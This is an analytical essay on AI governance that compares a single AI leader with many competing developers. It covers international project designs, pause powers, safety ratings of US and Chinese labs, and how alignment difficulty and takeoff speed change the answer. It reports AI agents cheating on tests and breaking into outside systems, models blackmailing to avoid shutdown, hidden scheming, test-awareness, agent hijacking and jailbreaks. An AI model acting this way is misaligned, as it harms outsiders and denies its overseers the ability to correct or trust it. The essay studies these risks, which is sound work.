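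Before the United States had any partners in the satellite network, its own agencies disagreed about who should own it. In 1961 the Defense Department wanted private ownership because it expected this to be faster. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with other countries, and the Justice Department agreed because it feared a monopoly. They compromised on COMSAT, a private company under some government influence. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts this dispute, which is a good example of Allison's bureaucratic politics.

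In 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to found Intelsat. The United States had 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed partners with another 12.5 per cent of the votes. On certain matters, such as budgets and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members couldn't agree within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so the European members could delay these decisions but couldn't block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

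Intelsat was quick to set up partly because its members postponed their hardest disagreements. They began negotiating permanent rules in 1969, and these took effect only in 1973. The rules capped the American share of votes at 40 per cent and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat. The satellites already covered every continent by then, so the slow negotiation did little harm.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders together 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models of their own, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Most decisions would need a simple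 majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

A draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* lists the major decisions, including choosing the company that develops the AI, limiting the values it may have, deploying a model and releasing its weights. Pausing a training run isn't on the list, so the United States could apparently order or refuse a pause by itself. Its partners would have some influence in advance, because two-thirds of the votes must approve a policy that ties further development to safety measures, and that policy could specify when the project has to pause.

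The draft treaty leaves out the separate consent of the founders, which could let the United States make every major decision alone. Companies may buy some of the last 23 per cent of the shares, but the shares they buy carry no votes. If companies bought all of it, America's 52 per cent would be just over two-thirds of the remaining 77 per cent, enough to decide alone unless the non-voting shares count towards the total. Requiring the consent of six of the nine founders would prevent this.

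Forethought would also give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the project's data centres, to keep the United States from seizing control. If each founder could use the switches alone, any of the nine governments could halt the project. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance a year of doing so by mistake or to win a concession, the yearly chance of an unnecessary halt would be 1 − 0.98<sup>9</sup>, or about 17 per cent. Requiring several founders to act together would make these halts rarer but might delay a necessary one. Forethought thinks the United States might reject the switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

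A merger of this kind removes some disagreement. Members agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval, and they share its profits in proportion to what they invest, so none of them gains by finishing before another. They would still have to settle other disagreements within the project, such as how much risk to accept and who should benefit. They would also have to replace the interim rules within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. They could be bargaining over their shares of power while deciding whether to hand research over to AI.

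The project might not resolve the disagreement with China. Forethought would encourage China to join, but not as a founder, because it presumes the United States wouldn't accept that. It notes that a small group can make decisions more easily, but that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war. Leaving China out would therefore make the project easier to run, even though China's cooperation might matter most. Forethought supports the idea only tentatively, and bureaucracy is among its main worries. The author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment.

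### The power to order a halt

Supporters of a single leader can argue that, even if it were internally divided, someone in it could order a halt, which nobody can do for a group of rivals. If five companies each have a 70 per cent chance of heeding a serious warning and decide independently, all five will stop only 17 per cent of the time. If they merged and internal disputes cut the new company's chance of heeding the warning to 40 per cent, the whole industry would still be more than twice as likely to stop.

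But rivals don't decide independently, because they see much of the same evidence and watch each other. If the five companies always made the same choice, all of them would stop 70 per cent of the time, and merging them would make a halt less likely. An agreement with a common inspector could make separate companies more likely to act alike by showing each that the others had stopped. A merger helps most when rivals distrust each other too much to respond to the same warning in the same way.

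The order about Fable 5 shows how quickly a command can take effect. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was complying, although it believed the government was wrong. The United States couldn't have given a Chinese developer the same order. However, the order only cut off access to two finished models. A halt to research would hurt a company more and be harder for outsiders to check.

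It is also easier to order a training run to stop than to direct the safety work that should follow. Allison distinguishes disturbing an organisation, which an order to stop does, from controlling it, which is needed to use the pause well. For months, the leader would have to move staff and chips to safety research, keep product teams from resuming the paused work under another name, and get honest reports from people and AI systems. A single leader's advantage is therefore greater at the start of a pause than later.

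A leader with no internal disagreement could stop development at once, but nobody inside would object if it continued when it should have stopped. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends building independent checks into such a project. Internal auditors would examine how it manages risk, and a team separate from the risk managers would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each stage of development. The project would also prepare for insiders trying to seize power.

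Independent judgement is most useful if it can lead to a halt. A project could let any one of three reviewers stop a run. If each reviewer misses a real danger 20 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. But if each also raises a false alarm on about 10 per cent of safe runs, the project will needlessly stop about 27 per cent of safe runs. A leader that is a year ahead could accept those delays much more easily than one that is seven weeks ahead.

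## How much depends on who leads?

A leader's power to order a halt makes AI safer only if the leader would use it when needed. The argument that a single leader would be safer depends on that leader being careful enough to use its lead for safety work, competent enough to do the work well, and able to act on warning signs from its own tests. An actor can have any of these traits without the others, and it can win the race with none of them.

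### Careful, competent and able to act

In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research describes what a careless AI company might look like. About ten employees take the danger of misaligned AI seriously, while the rest only say they do. The ten have perhaps 3 per cent of the company's computing power, and their colleagues will undo any safety measure that makes other work harder. Shlegeris finds it quite plausible that a clear leader in AI would be this irresponsible. One reader thought even this was too hopeful, because almost every useful safety measure interferes with other people's work, and guessed that the ten would get more like 0.3 per cent of the computing power.

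Current AI developers fall well short of what outside experts want. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for preventing the most extreme AI disasters. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

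The institute campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, so it is not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff". Companies also lose credit if they don't answer the institute's questionnaire. The grades are therefore better evidence of what companies publish and promise than of how safe their models are.

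Competence is especially hard to judge from published documents. Using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, the experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it ran a broad range of tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic, which ranked first overall, disclosed break-ins by its own models. Both companies cared enough about hacking to test for it, but they failed to contain the tests.

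A company may also discover a danger and still do nothing about it. The Future of Life Institute points out that OpenAI's executives can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that it's unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes. Its reviewers found no procedure at xAI connecting a dangerous test result to the decision to release a model. Companies paused some work in 2026, but mostly after their agents had attacked outsiders, and a scheming AI might not give such an obvious warning.

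### The break-even chance

A short calculation gives the chance of a careful leader that the case for a single leader needs. Let *g* be the risk of catastrophe under a careful leader, *b* the risk under a careless one and *m* the risk with many actors. If the chance that the leader is careful is *c*, the overall risk with a single leader is *cg* + (1 − *c*)*b*. This is lower than *m* only if

*c* > (*b* − *m*)/(*b* − *g*).

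With *g* = 10 per cent, *b* = 50 per cent and *m* = 35 per cent, the leader must have a better than 37.5 per cent chance of being careful. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows any of these risks. The answer changes quickly with the risk assigned to a world of many actors:

| Risk with many actors (*m*) | Chance of a careful leader needed |
|---|---|
| 15% | 87.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
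| 35% | 37.5% |
| 45% | 12.5% |

If the risk with many actors is 10 per cent or less, even a leader that is certain to be careful would be no safer, while if that risk is above 50 per cent, even a careless leader would be safer. Two people who have the same opinion of the likely leader can therefore disagree about whether to want one, because they differ on how dangerous many actors would be.

The length of the lead also matters, because a careful leader with only a few weeks to spare can't do much more safety work than a careless one. If the short lead raises *g* from 10 to 30 per cent, then at *m* = 35 per cent the required chance that the leader is careful doubles to 75 per cent.

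In this calculation, a "careful" leader must try to be safe, be competent and be able to act. A leader that tries but lacks competence or the ability to act may be nearly as dangerous as one that doesn't try. If each trait has an independent 70 per cent chance, the leader has all three only 34 per cent of the time, just below the 37.5 per cent needed. But the traits probably go together, since an organisation that takes safety seriously is more likely to hire good safety researchers and listen to them. If they always went together, the chance of having all three would be 70 per cent.

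Measures that make a careful leader more likely can also make a transition with many actors safer. Suppose a new law raises the chance of a careful leader from 40 to 60 per cent, and also forces competing companies to take enough precautions to lower *m* from 35 to 25 per cent. A single leader is slightly safer before the law, with a risk of 34 per cent against 35, but slightly more dangerous afterwards, with a risk of 26 per cent against 25. Good regulation therefore makes the transition safer with one leader or with many, but it doesn't necessarily strengthen the argument for a single leader.

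### Who wins a race?

The selection problem is that the leader may be much less likely to be careful than a developer picked at random. Money, chips and staff that go to safety can't go to making AI more capable, so a race favours whoever spends least on safety.

For example, suppose two equally skilled companies have the same resources. One spends 30 per cent of them on safety and the other 5 per cent, and both spend the rest on capability. The careless company then advances 95/70, or about 1.36, times as fast. If it needs 24 months to reach some level of AI, the careful company needs almost 33.

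If a share *q* of developers is careful, and each careless developer is *r* times as likely to win as each careful one, the chance of a careful winner is

*q* / (*q* + *r*(1 − *q*)).

If half the developers are careful, but each careless one is twice as likely to win as each careful one, the winner will be careful a third of the time. That is too low for the example with *m* = 35 per cent, although picking the leader at random would give a careful one half the time, which is enough.

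The race can also make careful developers less careful. Some of the companies that weakened their pause promises cited competitors as a reason. A company's early record may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave when it's about to win.

Careful developers may have advantages too, though. They may attract better researchers (as Amodei believes Anthropic does), customers who want reliable products, and governments willing to trust them with sensitive work. Some safety work also improves the product, for instance by stopping users from jailbreaking it. In the example above, the careful company would keep pace if its reputation brought it 36 per cent more resources. If careful developers became twice as likely to win as careless ones, *r* would be one half, and the winner would be careful two-thirds of the time.

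There is some evidence that more successful AI developers also do better on safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta had the highest capability scores in Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, and they also had the best safety grades. But this could be because rich companies can afford both better models and larger safety teams. Laws may also be part of the explanation, since several companies published fuller safety policies as American and European deadlines approached. Caution can also lose a company business, as when Anthropic lost its Pentagon work after insisting on limits to military use.

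A government could reduce the selection problem by choosing the leader itself, for example by giving the most chips to the company with the best safety record. But it would need a reliable way to compare safety records, and it might instead prefer a company that is obedient or fast. The problem would also continue inside the chosen project, because a project expected to become very powerful attracts people who want power.

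A leader may also become less careful as it pulls ahead, when its decisions matter most. Once its staff and customers have nowhere comparable to go, it needs their approval less.

### Companies, states and coalitions

The incentives of a leader depend on what kind of actor it is.

| Leader | Incentive for safety | Ability to pause | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Fears lawsuits and loss of customers, but would bear little of the cost of a global disaster | Can stop its own work quickly, though investors or officials may object | Courts, regulators, journalists and competitors, limited by trade secrets |
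| Democratic state | Voters can punish a disaster, but may fear falling behind even more | Can order its companies to stop, though a new government may reverse the order | Parliament, courts and journalists, limited by military secrecy |
| Authoritarian state | Rulers fear AI they can't control, but may welcome AI that controls citizens | Can order a stop without public consent, if officials dare to report the danger | Mostly foreign governments |
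| Coalition | Members together bear more of the cost of a disaster | Depends on who can order or block a pause | Members can watch each other, but outsiders may see little |

A democratic state has the best institutions for outside scrutiny, but they work badly when a project is secret. According to the Future of Life Institute, interviewers asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the company's system, but maintained that the use didn't cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. If a developer can't find out how its own government uses its AI, the public will find it even harder. A secret national project could therefore lose much of the scrutiny that makes a democratic state an attractive leader.

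An authoritarian government could pause an AI project without worrying about shareholders or the next election. But its officials may hide bad news from their superiors, and journalists can't easily expose the concealment. Its citizens also have few ways to object if the AI works as the rulers intend. This is Bostrom's political problem, and a pause for alignment research would not help solve it.

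A coalition takes more people's interests into account than a single state does, but usually far from everyone's. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, and the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal have about 9 per cent. Everyone else could suffer in a disaster without having had a founder's vote on the risk. A coalition's main advantage over a single state is that its members can check each other, provided they have the right to see what the project is doing and the power to stop it.

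The type of leader doesn't determine how careful that leader is. A reckless elected president could be more dangerous than a cautious autocrat, at least for the risk of losing control of AI. But a democracy can more easily correct or replace a reckless leader through courts and elections, if those still work once the leader has very powerful AI.

### Anthropic's argument for democratic leadership

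In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI. It expects the countries that build the best systems to shape the rules for using them. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that need. AI could also shift the military balance, since a government that controls a new model could put it to military use within weeks.

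Anthropic also makes the argument about racing pressure and adds that governments in a close race may hesitate to regulate their developers. It believes a clear American lead would relieve some of this pressure and give America more influence over AI safety in China.

The danger of a close race is a reason to want one actor far ahead, whoever that is. A large Chinese lead would end the close race too. Anthropic's preference for democracies therefore depends on the danger of authoritarian rule and on its claim that Chinese laboratories are less careful than American ones.

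It offers two main figures for the second claim. The first is that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The second is from the jailbreak test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

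The 3-of-13 figure comes from Anthropic, which competes with these companies, but other accounts support the general picture. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details of safety evaluations for their models. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* reports that DeepSeek released the weights of its V3.2 model without any documented safety testing. But a company can test a model without publishing the results, so the figure may understate how much testing Chinese developers do.

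The jailbreak result comes from *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, first published in September 2025 by NIST, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It covers tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. In a separate test, AI agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In simulations, the diverted agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

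These are large differences, but all four American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the result compares one Chinese developer with two American ones and doesn't show how xAI or Meta would have done. The centre is also part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the announcement to declare that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to want independent replication, but not to dismiss the result.

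Newer Chinese models may be harder to jailbreak. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks and agent hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. But GLM-5.2 still helped develop cyberattacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did.

### The American record

The jailbreak tests measure whether a model refuses to help a malicious user. The danger of misalignment depends more on whether a developer can control its own AI, which these tests don't measure. The best-known failures of control in 2026, from the attack on Hugging Face to the break-ins by Anthropic's models, involved American companies' models, so the companies whose models refuse malicious users most reliably can still lose control of their own agents.

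These incidents are stronger evidence against assuming that an American leader would be safe than for preferring a Chinese one, because they don't prove that Chinese developers are better at control. American companies have more capable agents, which can do more damage when something goes wrong, and they disclosed at least some of their failures. A Chinese company might have had a similar incident without reporting it.

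The safety grades also show how much American companies differ from each other:

| Company | Country | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 |

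The American companies average about 1.8 and the Chinese ones about 0.7, a difference of roughly one point. The difference between Anthropic and xAI is twice as large. Mistral came last, although it is based in a democracy and the European Union regulates AI more strictly than most places. The case for preferring an American leader because of Anthropic's record therefore depends on how likely the leader is to be Anthropic rather than xAI.

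Even if an American leader is more likely to be careful than a Chinese one, a single American leader may still be less safe than many actors. Suppose an American leader has a 35 per cent chance of being careful and a Chinese leader has a 20 per cent chance. The American leader is the safer of the two, but both chances are below the 37.5 per cent needed in the earlier example for a single leader to be as safe as many actors. Anthropic's evidence helps much more with choosing between leaders than with deciding whether to have a single leader.

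### Safety work in China

Chinese developers have made safety promises similar to those of their foreign competitors. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments modelled on those developers from around the world had made in Seoul. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was missing from a second round in 2025, and that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, although compliance was also uneven elsewhere.

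Some of the most serious Chinese work on AI safety takes place outside the companies. In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a detailed plan for managing extreme risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models that it ran using software from Britain's AI Security Institute. China also founded an AI safety association that year, but it had no dedicated staff or budget. AI Frontiers describes Chinese safety work as far less mature than American work.

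Outsiders can learn little from official Chinese tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests by a state-backed research academy that found high risks in Chinese models. In most of the results, the academy didn't say which model had which problem. The tests are evidence that Chinese institutions look for such risks, but customers and foreign governments can't use anonymous results to pressure a particular company.

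Chinese developers also face legal duties that their American competitors don't. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits China's binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents with making its companies more accountable in some respects than Western ones. But the 2026 edition criticises Chinese companies for leaving the most extreme risks entirely to the government, which its reviewers call "complete passivity". If a Chinese company led, its caution might therefore depend on what the government requires of it.

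So far the Chinese state has mostly sought political control over AI. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) finds that regulators still focus on whether AI content follows state rules, rather than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that some of what the Chinese state calls safety would be unsafe by the standards of freer societies. For example, a model that reliably repeats propaganda can count as safe. In NIST's tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

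Chinese officials take an interest in extreme risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that one of the country's seven top officials warned against unrestrained AI competition at the World Economic Forum in Davos. By September 2026, China's AI regulator had raised concerns about losing control of AI and about combining AI with biology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. ByteDance set up a new safety department soon afterwards. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank gives loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considers the danger unlikely in the near term. A government that holds this view would have little reason to use a long lead to work on alignment.

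American policy may affect how careful Chinese developers are. Several people the Asia Society interviewed argued that export controls leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. These interviewees may stand to gain if the controls are lifted, and a laboratory with more chips might use them all to make its models more capable. But if their argument is right, the controls make a Chinese developer less likely to lead and more dangerous if it does.

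## How do alignment difficulty and takeoff speed change the answer?

Even a careful and competent leader needs enough time to align its AI. If the work takes two weeks, the leader can finish it even with a rival close behind. If it takes ten years, a few more months of lead hardly help. A longer lead can decide the outcome only if the work takes roughly as long as the lead lasts. How long the lead lasts depends partly on takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it.

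### The value of six more months

Suppose a leader could extend its usable lead from three months to nine. Nobody knows how long alignment will take, but a lognormal distribution is a simple way to describe the uncertainty. It is a bell curve drawn on a scale where each step multiplies the time. The true time is equally likely to be above or below the median. The spread here is a factor of three, so there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true time is between a third of the median and three times the median.

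If the median is *M* and the usable lead is *L*, the leader finishes in time with probability

Φ(ln(*L*/*M*) / ln 3),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With a median of a year and a lead of three months, *L*/*M* is 0.25, and the formula gives Φ(−1.26), or about 10 per cent. With a lead of nine months, it gives Φ(−0.26), or about 40 per cent.

| Median time needed | Chance of finishing with 3 months | Chance of finishing with 9 months | Gain |
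|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 95% | Over 99% | 5 points |
| Three months | 50% | 84% | 34 points |
| One year | 10% | 40% | 29 points |
| Ten years | Under 0.1% | 1% | 1 point |

The six extra months help most, by 38 points, if the median estimate of how long alignment will take is about five months. Someone who expects alignment to take weeks may think the extra months are unnecessary, while someone who expects it to take decades may think they are too few to matter. The case for a long lead should therefore appeal most to people whose estimates fall in between.

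The merged American project from the earlier example had two months of usable lead. By the same formula, it would have a 5 per cent chance of finishing the safety work in that time if the median time needed were a year. If its total lead grew to 18 months, leaving 13 for safety, the chance would rise to 53 per cent. With a median of ten years, 13 months would give it a 2 per cent chance.

### What the model leaves out

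The table treats the median as known, but people are very unsure of it. Someone who considers all four medians equally likely should expect the extra six months to add about 17 points. A wider spread around each median brings the gains closer together. If the spread is a factor of ten, the gain falls from 29 to 18 points for a median of one year and rises from 1 to 8 points for a median of ten years. Greater uncertainty about the difficulty of alignment therefore makes it harder to conclude that a longer lead would be either useless or decisive.

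The model also assumes that the leader knows when it has finished. If a quarter of the solutions that look finished contain a serious hidden flaw, the extra time adds about 26 points instead of 34 when the median is three months. More time might help the leader find such flaws, but only if it has a test that can reveal them.

Under a lognormal distribution, every problem gets solved eventually, which may be too optimistic, because people might never find a way to align an AI far more capable than themselves. The model is too pessimistic in another respect, because unfinished work has no value in it. A leader that runs out of time halfway may still have made its AI less dangerous, or learned enough to know that it should stop.

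Finally, the time needed to align an AI may depend on how capable it is. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) observes that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. A company might align one model in three months and then discover that the next one needs a year.

### The case that alignment is easy

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work on AI safety at Redwood Research and FAR.AI, thinks present alignment methods will probably be enough. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* (2025), he recalls the fear that training AI to maximise an imperfect measure of success would produce a ruthless machine. Developers have since trained models much harder, and in his view this has mostly made them better at doing what developers want. He believes models learn what people consider good from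 the human writing they train on, so later training only has to push them towards it.

He cites an experiment in which an AI stock trader, under pressure from its managers, made an illegal trade on inside information. When the instructions clearly discouraged this, the rate of misbehaviour fell almost to zero. He thinks this suggests that the AI had misread its managers' wishes rather than pursued aims of its own. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to be honest using a lie detector that reads the model's internal activity, which reduced its rate of lying from 25 to 5 per cent.

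Garriga-Alonso also points out that models write out their reasoning, and that nobody has caught one planning to take over the world. He expects each aligned model to help supervise a slightly more capable successor. If he is right, the median belongs in the top row of the table. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he left his safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

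Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, makes a more cautious case in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Anthropic has one AI try to provoke another into misbehaving, while a third judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved greatly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Simple changes in training almost eliminated behaviour such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down.

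A model might get a better score because it has learned to recognise tests. Anthropic looked inside its models to estimate this effect and concluded that it was small compared with the overall improvement. When the company removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, the model became less suspicious and better behaved. Leike says he can't vouch for other companies' models.

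Like Greenblatt, Leike thinks people only have to align an AI that can take over alignment research, not superintelligence. He expects human researchers to understand this AI's work. But he calls current alignment work "easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce. He reports little progress in 2025 on training AI for hard tasks that have no clear right answer, and he warns that AI may improve itself too quickly for anyone to finish the work. He gives no estimate in months.

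David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has also become more hopeful. According to Transformer, in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research makes no further progress. On this view, people would most likely survive even if no actor had a lead. But a longer lead would still be worth having if it could remove even a small part of the remaining risk.

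All three stated these views before the summer of 2026. Garriga-Alonso had written that each new release seemed to cheat less on its tests. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began with agents looking for ways to cheat on a test, which makes it harder to believe that the methods of 2025 are already enough. The attack is weaker evidence against Leike's view, because he never claimed the work was done and a company can try to correct misbehaviour once it has discovered it.

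### The case that alignment is hard

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods for weaknesses, agrees with Leike that current models behave fairly well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he uses a scale of difficulty by his colleague Chris Olah, on which alignment might be trivial, as hard as inventing the steam engine, as hard as the Apollo moon landings, or as hard as P versus NP, a mathematical problem unsolved for more than fifty years. Hubinger thinks the Apollo level remains quite possible.

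Hubinger argues that the evidence so far comes from the easy cases. When a model misbehaves today, people can usually read what it did and see that it was wrong. They will lose this check once models do work too complicated for people to judge. A more capable model may also be better at hiding its aims.

He has put rough odds on three ways in which training could produce a catastrophically misaligned AI:

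| Source of the misalignment | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% in early 2024, since lowered to 1–5% |
| Further training that brings out a harmful personality | 10–15% in early 2024 |
| Training on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% in early 2024 |

Hubinger worries most about training AI on long tasks. Training an AI to run a business for years, for example, rewards it for gaining money and influence and for avoiding shutdown. If it develops long-term aims of its own, it has a reason to appear aligned so that its developers won't change those aims. When Hubinger wrote this, companies had done little training of this kind, so their models' good behaviour was weak evidence about the danger. Garriga-Alonso could reply that there was also little evidence about earlier feared problems, which turned out to be milder than expected. They therefore disagree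 largely about how far good results with present models will carry over to training that has barely begun.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives one of the few explicit estimates of how long alignment will take. In an interview recorded in late July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says that a few months probably aren't enough and that it will probably take more than a year. His main reason is that some failures, such as scheming, can stay hidden until it's too late to correct them. OpenAI could learn from the attack on Hugging Face because it discovered the attack, but it can't learn that way from a failure that no test reveals.

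Kokotajlo also expects developers to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes to restart training with a different design. Three four-month interruptions would take a year, even if all of them succeeded. A leader could therefore use up its whole lead on an early problem and have no time left for a later one.

Safer designs may also be slower. Today's models do much of their long reasoning in words that people can read. Kokotajlo imagines that models could become five times as efficient by reasoning in an internal code called neuralese instead, but this might defeat safety methods that rely on reading the words. If chips and better methods together quadruple a developer's effective computing power each year, giving up that fivefold gain would set the leader back about 14 months, which alone could be enough to lose the lead.

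Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve the problem. He finds it plausible that a billion honest AIs, each as good as a human researcher and working at 100 times human speed, could solve it in a few years. He adds that some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, doubt that people would have honest AIs to do this work, because they expect developers to approve AIs that only seem honest.

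Kokotajlo bases his estimate partly on the general observation that most large projects take more than three months, not on a list of tasks. A long estimate also supports the slowdown his group proposes, but his argument about hidden failures doesn't depend on the exact figure. If we take his view to mean a median of 18 months, extending the usable lead from three months to nine raises the chance of finishing from 5 to 26 per cent. That would be a large improvement, though the leader would still probably run out of time.

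Greenblatt's view also supports the middle of the table. Transformer reports that he thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 per cent with international coordination and heavy investment in safety, because the risk depends strongly on how hard people try. If so, extra months of safety work should be valuable, whether they come from a leader's advantage or from an agreement.

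### Three months at two speeds

At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a three-month lead is a gap of 3.5 points. That is slightly more than the gap between OpenAI's and Google's best models in spring 2026, when their margins of error overlapped. A follower three months behind can do nearly everything the leader can.

Now suppose the leader's AI makes its research ten times as fast, while the follower continues at the old pace for another three months. In that time the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace, or 35 points. The gap would be like the one between the best model of spring 2026 and GPT-4, the best model two and a half years earlier. A lead that hardly mattered before the speed-up could then give the leader an enormous advantage.

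Progress doesn't have to jump for this to happen. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares takeoff to Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher than the points next to it. He discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from doing 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years. Davidson expects significantly superhuman systems within another year.

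Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a fast takeoff favours a single winner. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before any other has begun. If it lasts years, several projects can go through it at the same time. For example, a follower seven months behind would be about four-fifths of the way through a three-year takeoff when the leader finished, but wouldn't yet have started a three-month one.

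### Can a slow takeoff produce a decisive advantage?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even a slow takeoff could leave one project able to take over the world. He started from alignment researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but go 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo claimed that at several points in the past 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world could have conquered it. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when navies had iron-hulled steamships. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years should have the same effect.

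Kokotajlo argued that a project can have more knowledge than any single rival if it keeps its own discoveries secret and uses everyone else's public ones. He was answering the usual objection that no project could invent more than the rest of the world combined, which he thought it didn't need to do. He also thought research would speed up more than spying and leaks, and that investors would let an AI company go years without a profit. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage in such a takeoff at 30 per cent or more.

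In early 2021 he withdrew a central part of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. If everyone makes discoveries ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ones to stay a year ahead.

He compares the projects to two identical cars that speed up one after the other as they join a motorway. If one starts three seconds earlier, the distance between them grows, but it stays three seconds ahead. The same happens if each project speeds up through its own discoveries. Public discoveries act like a strong wind that pushes both cars at once, so the car in front barely gains any distance and the time between them shrinks.

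The table applies the idea to a leader that is three months ahead when a tenfold speed-up begins, and shows the position three months later. The last column assumes that alignment would take a year at today's pace and that the leader can use its whole lead to work on it. Greenblatt's rule of thumb implies that making AI research ten times as fast would make safety research about four times as fast, so the median falls from a year to three months.

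| Who gets the speed-up | Gap, in months of progress at the old pace | Lead | Chance of finishing alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 months | 10% |
| The leader at once, the follower three months later | 30 | 3 months | 50% |
| Both get 90% of it at once, the follower gets the rest three months later | 5.7 | 17 days | 7% |
| Both at once | 3 | 9 days | 2% |

A general speed-up can therefore hurt the leader even though its safety research also goes faster. If the leader sells its best research tools, it may shrink its own lead from three months to little more than a week. It does better if it keeps them, but that also moves it closer to a decisive advantage. So the conditions that give a careful leader the most time for safety also pose the greatest threat to everyone else.

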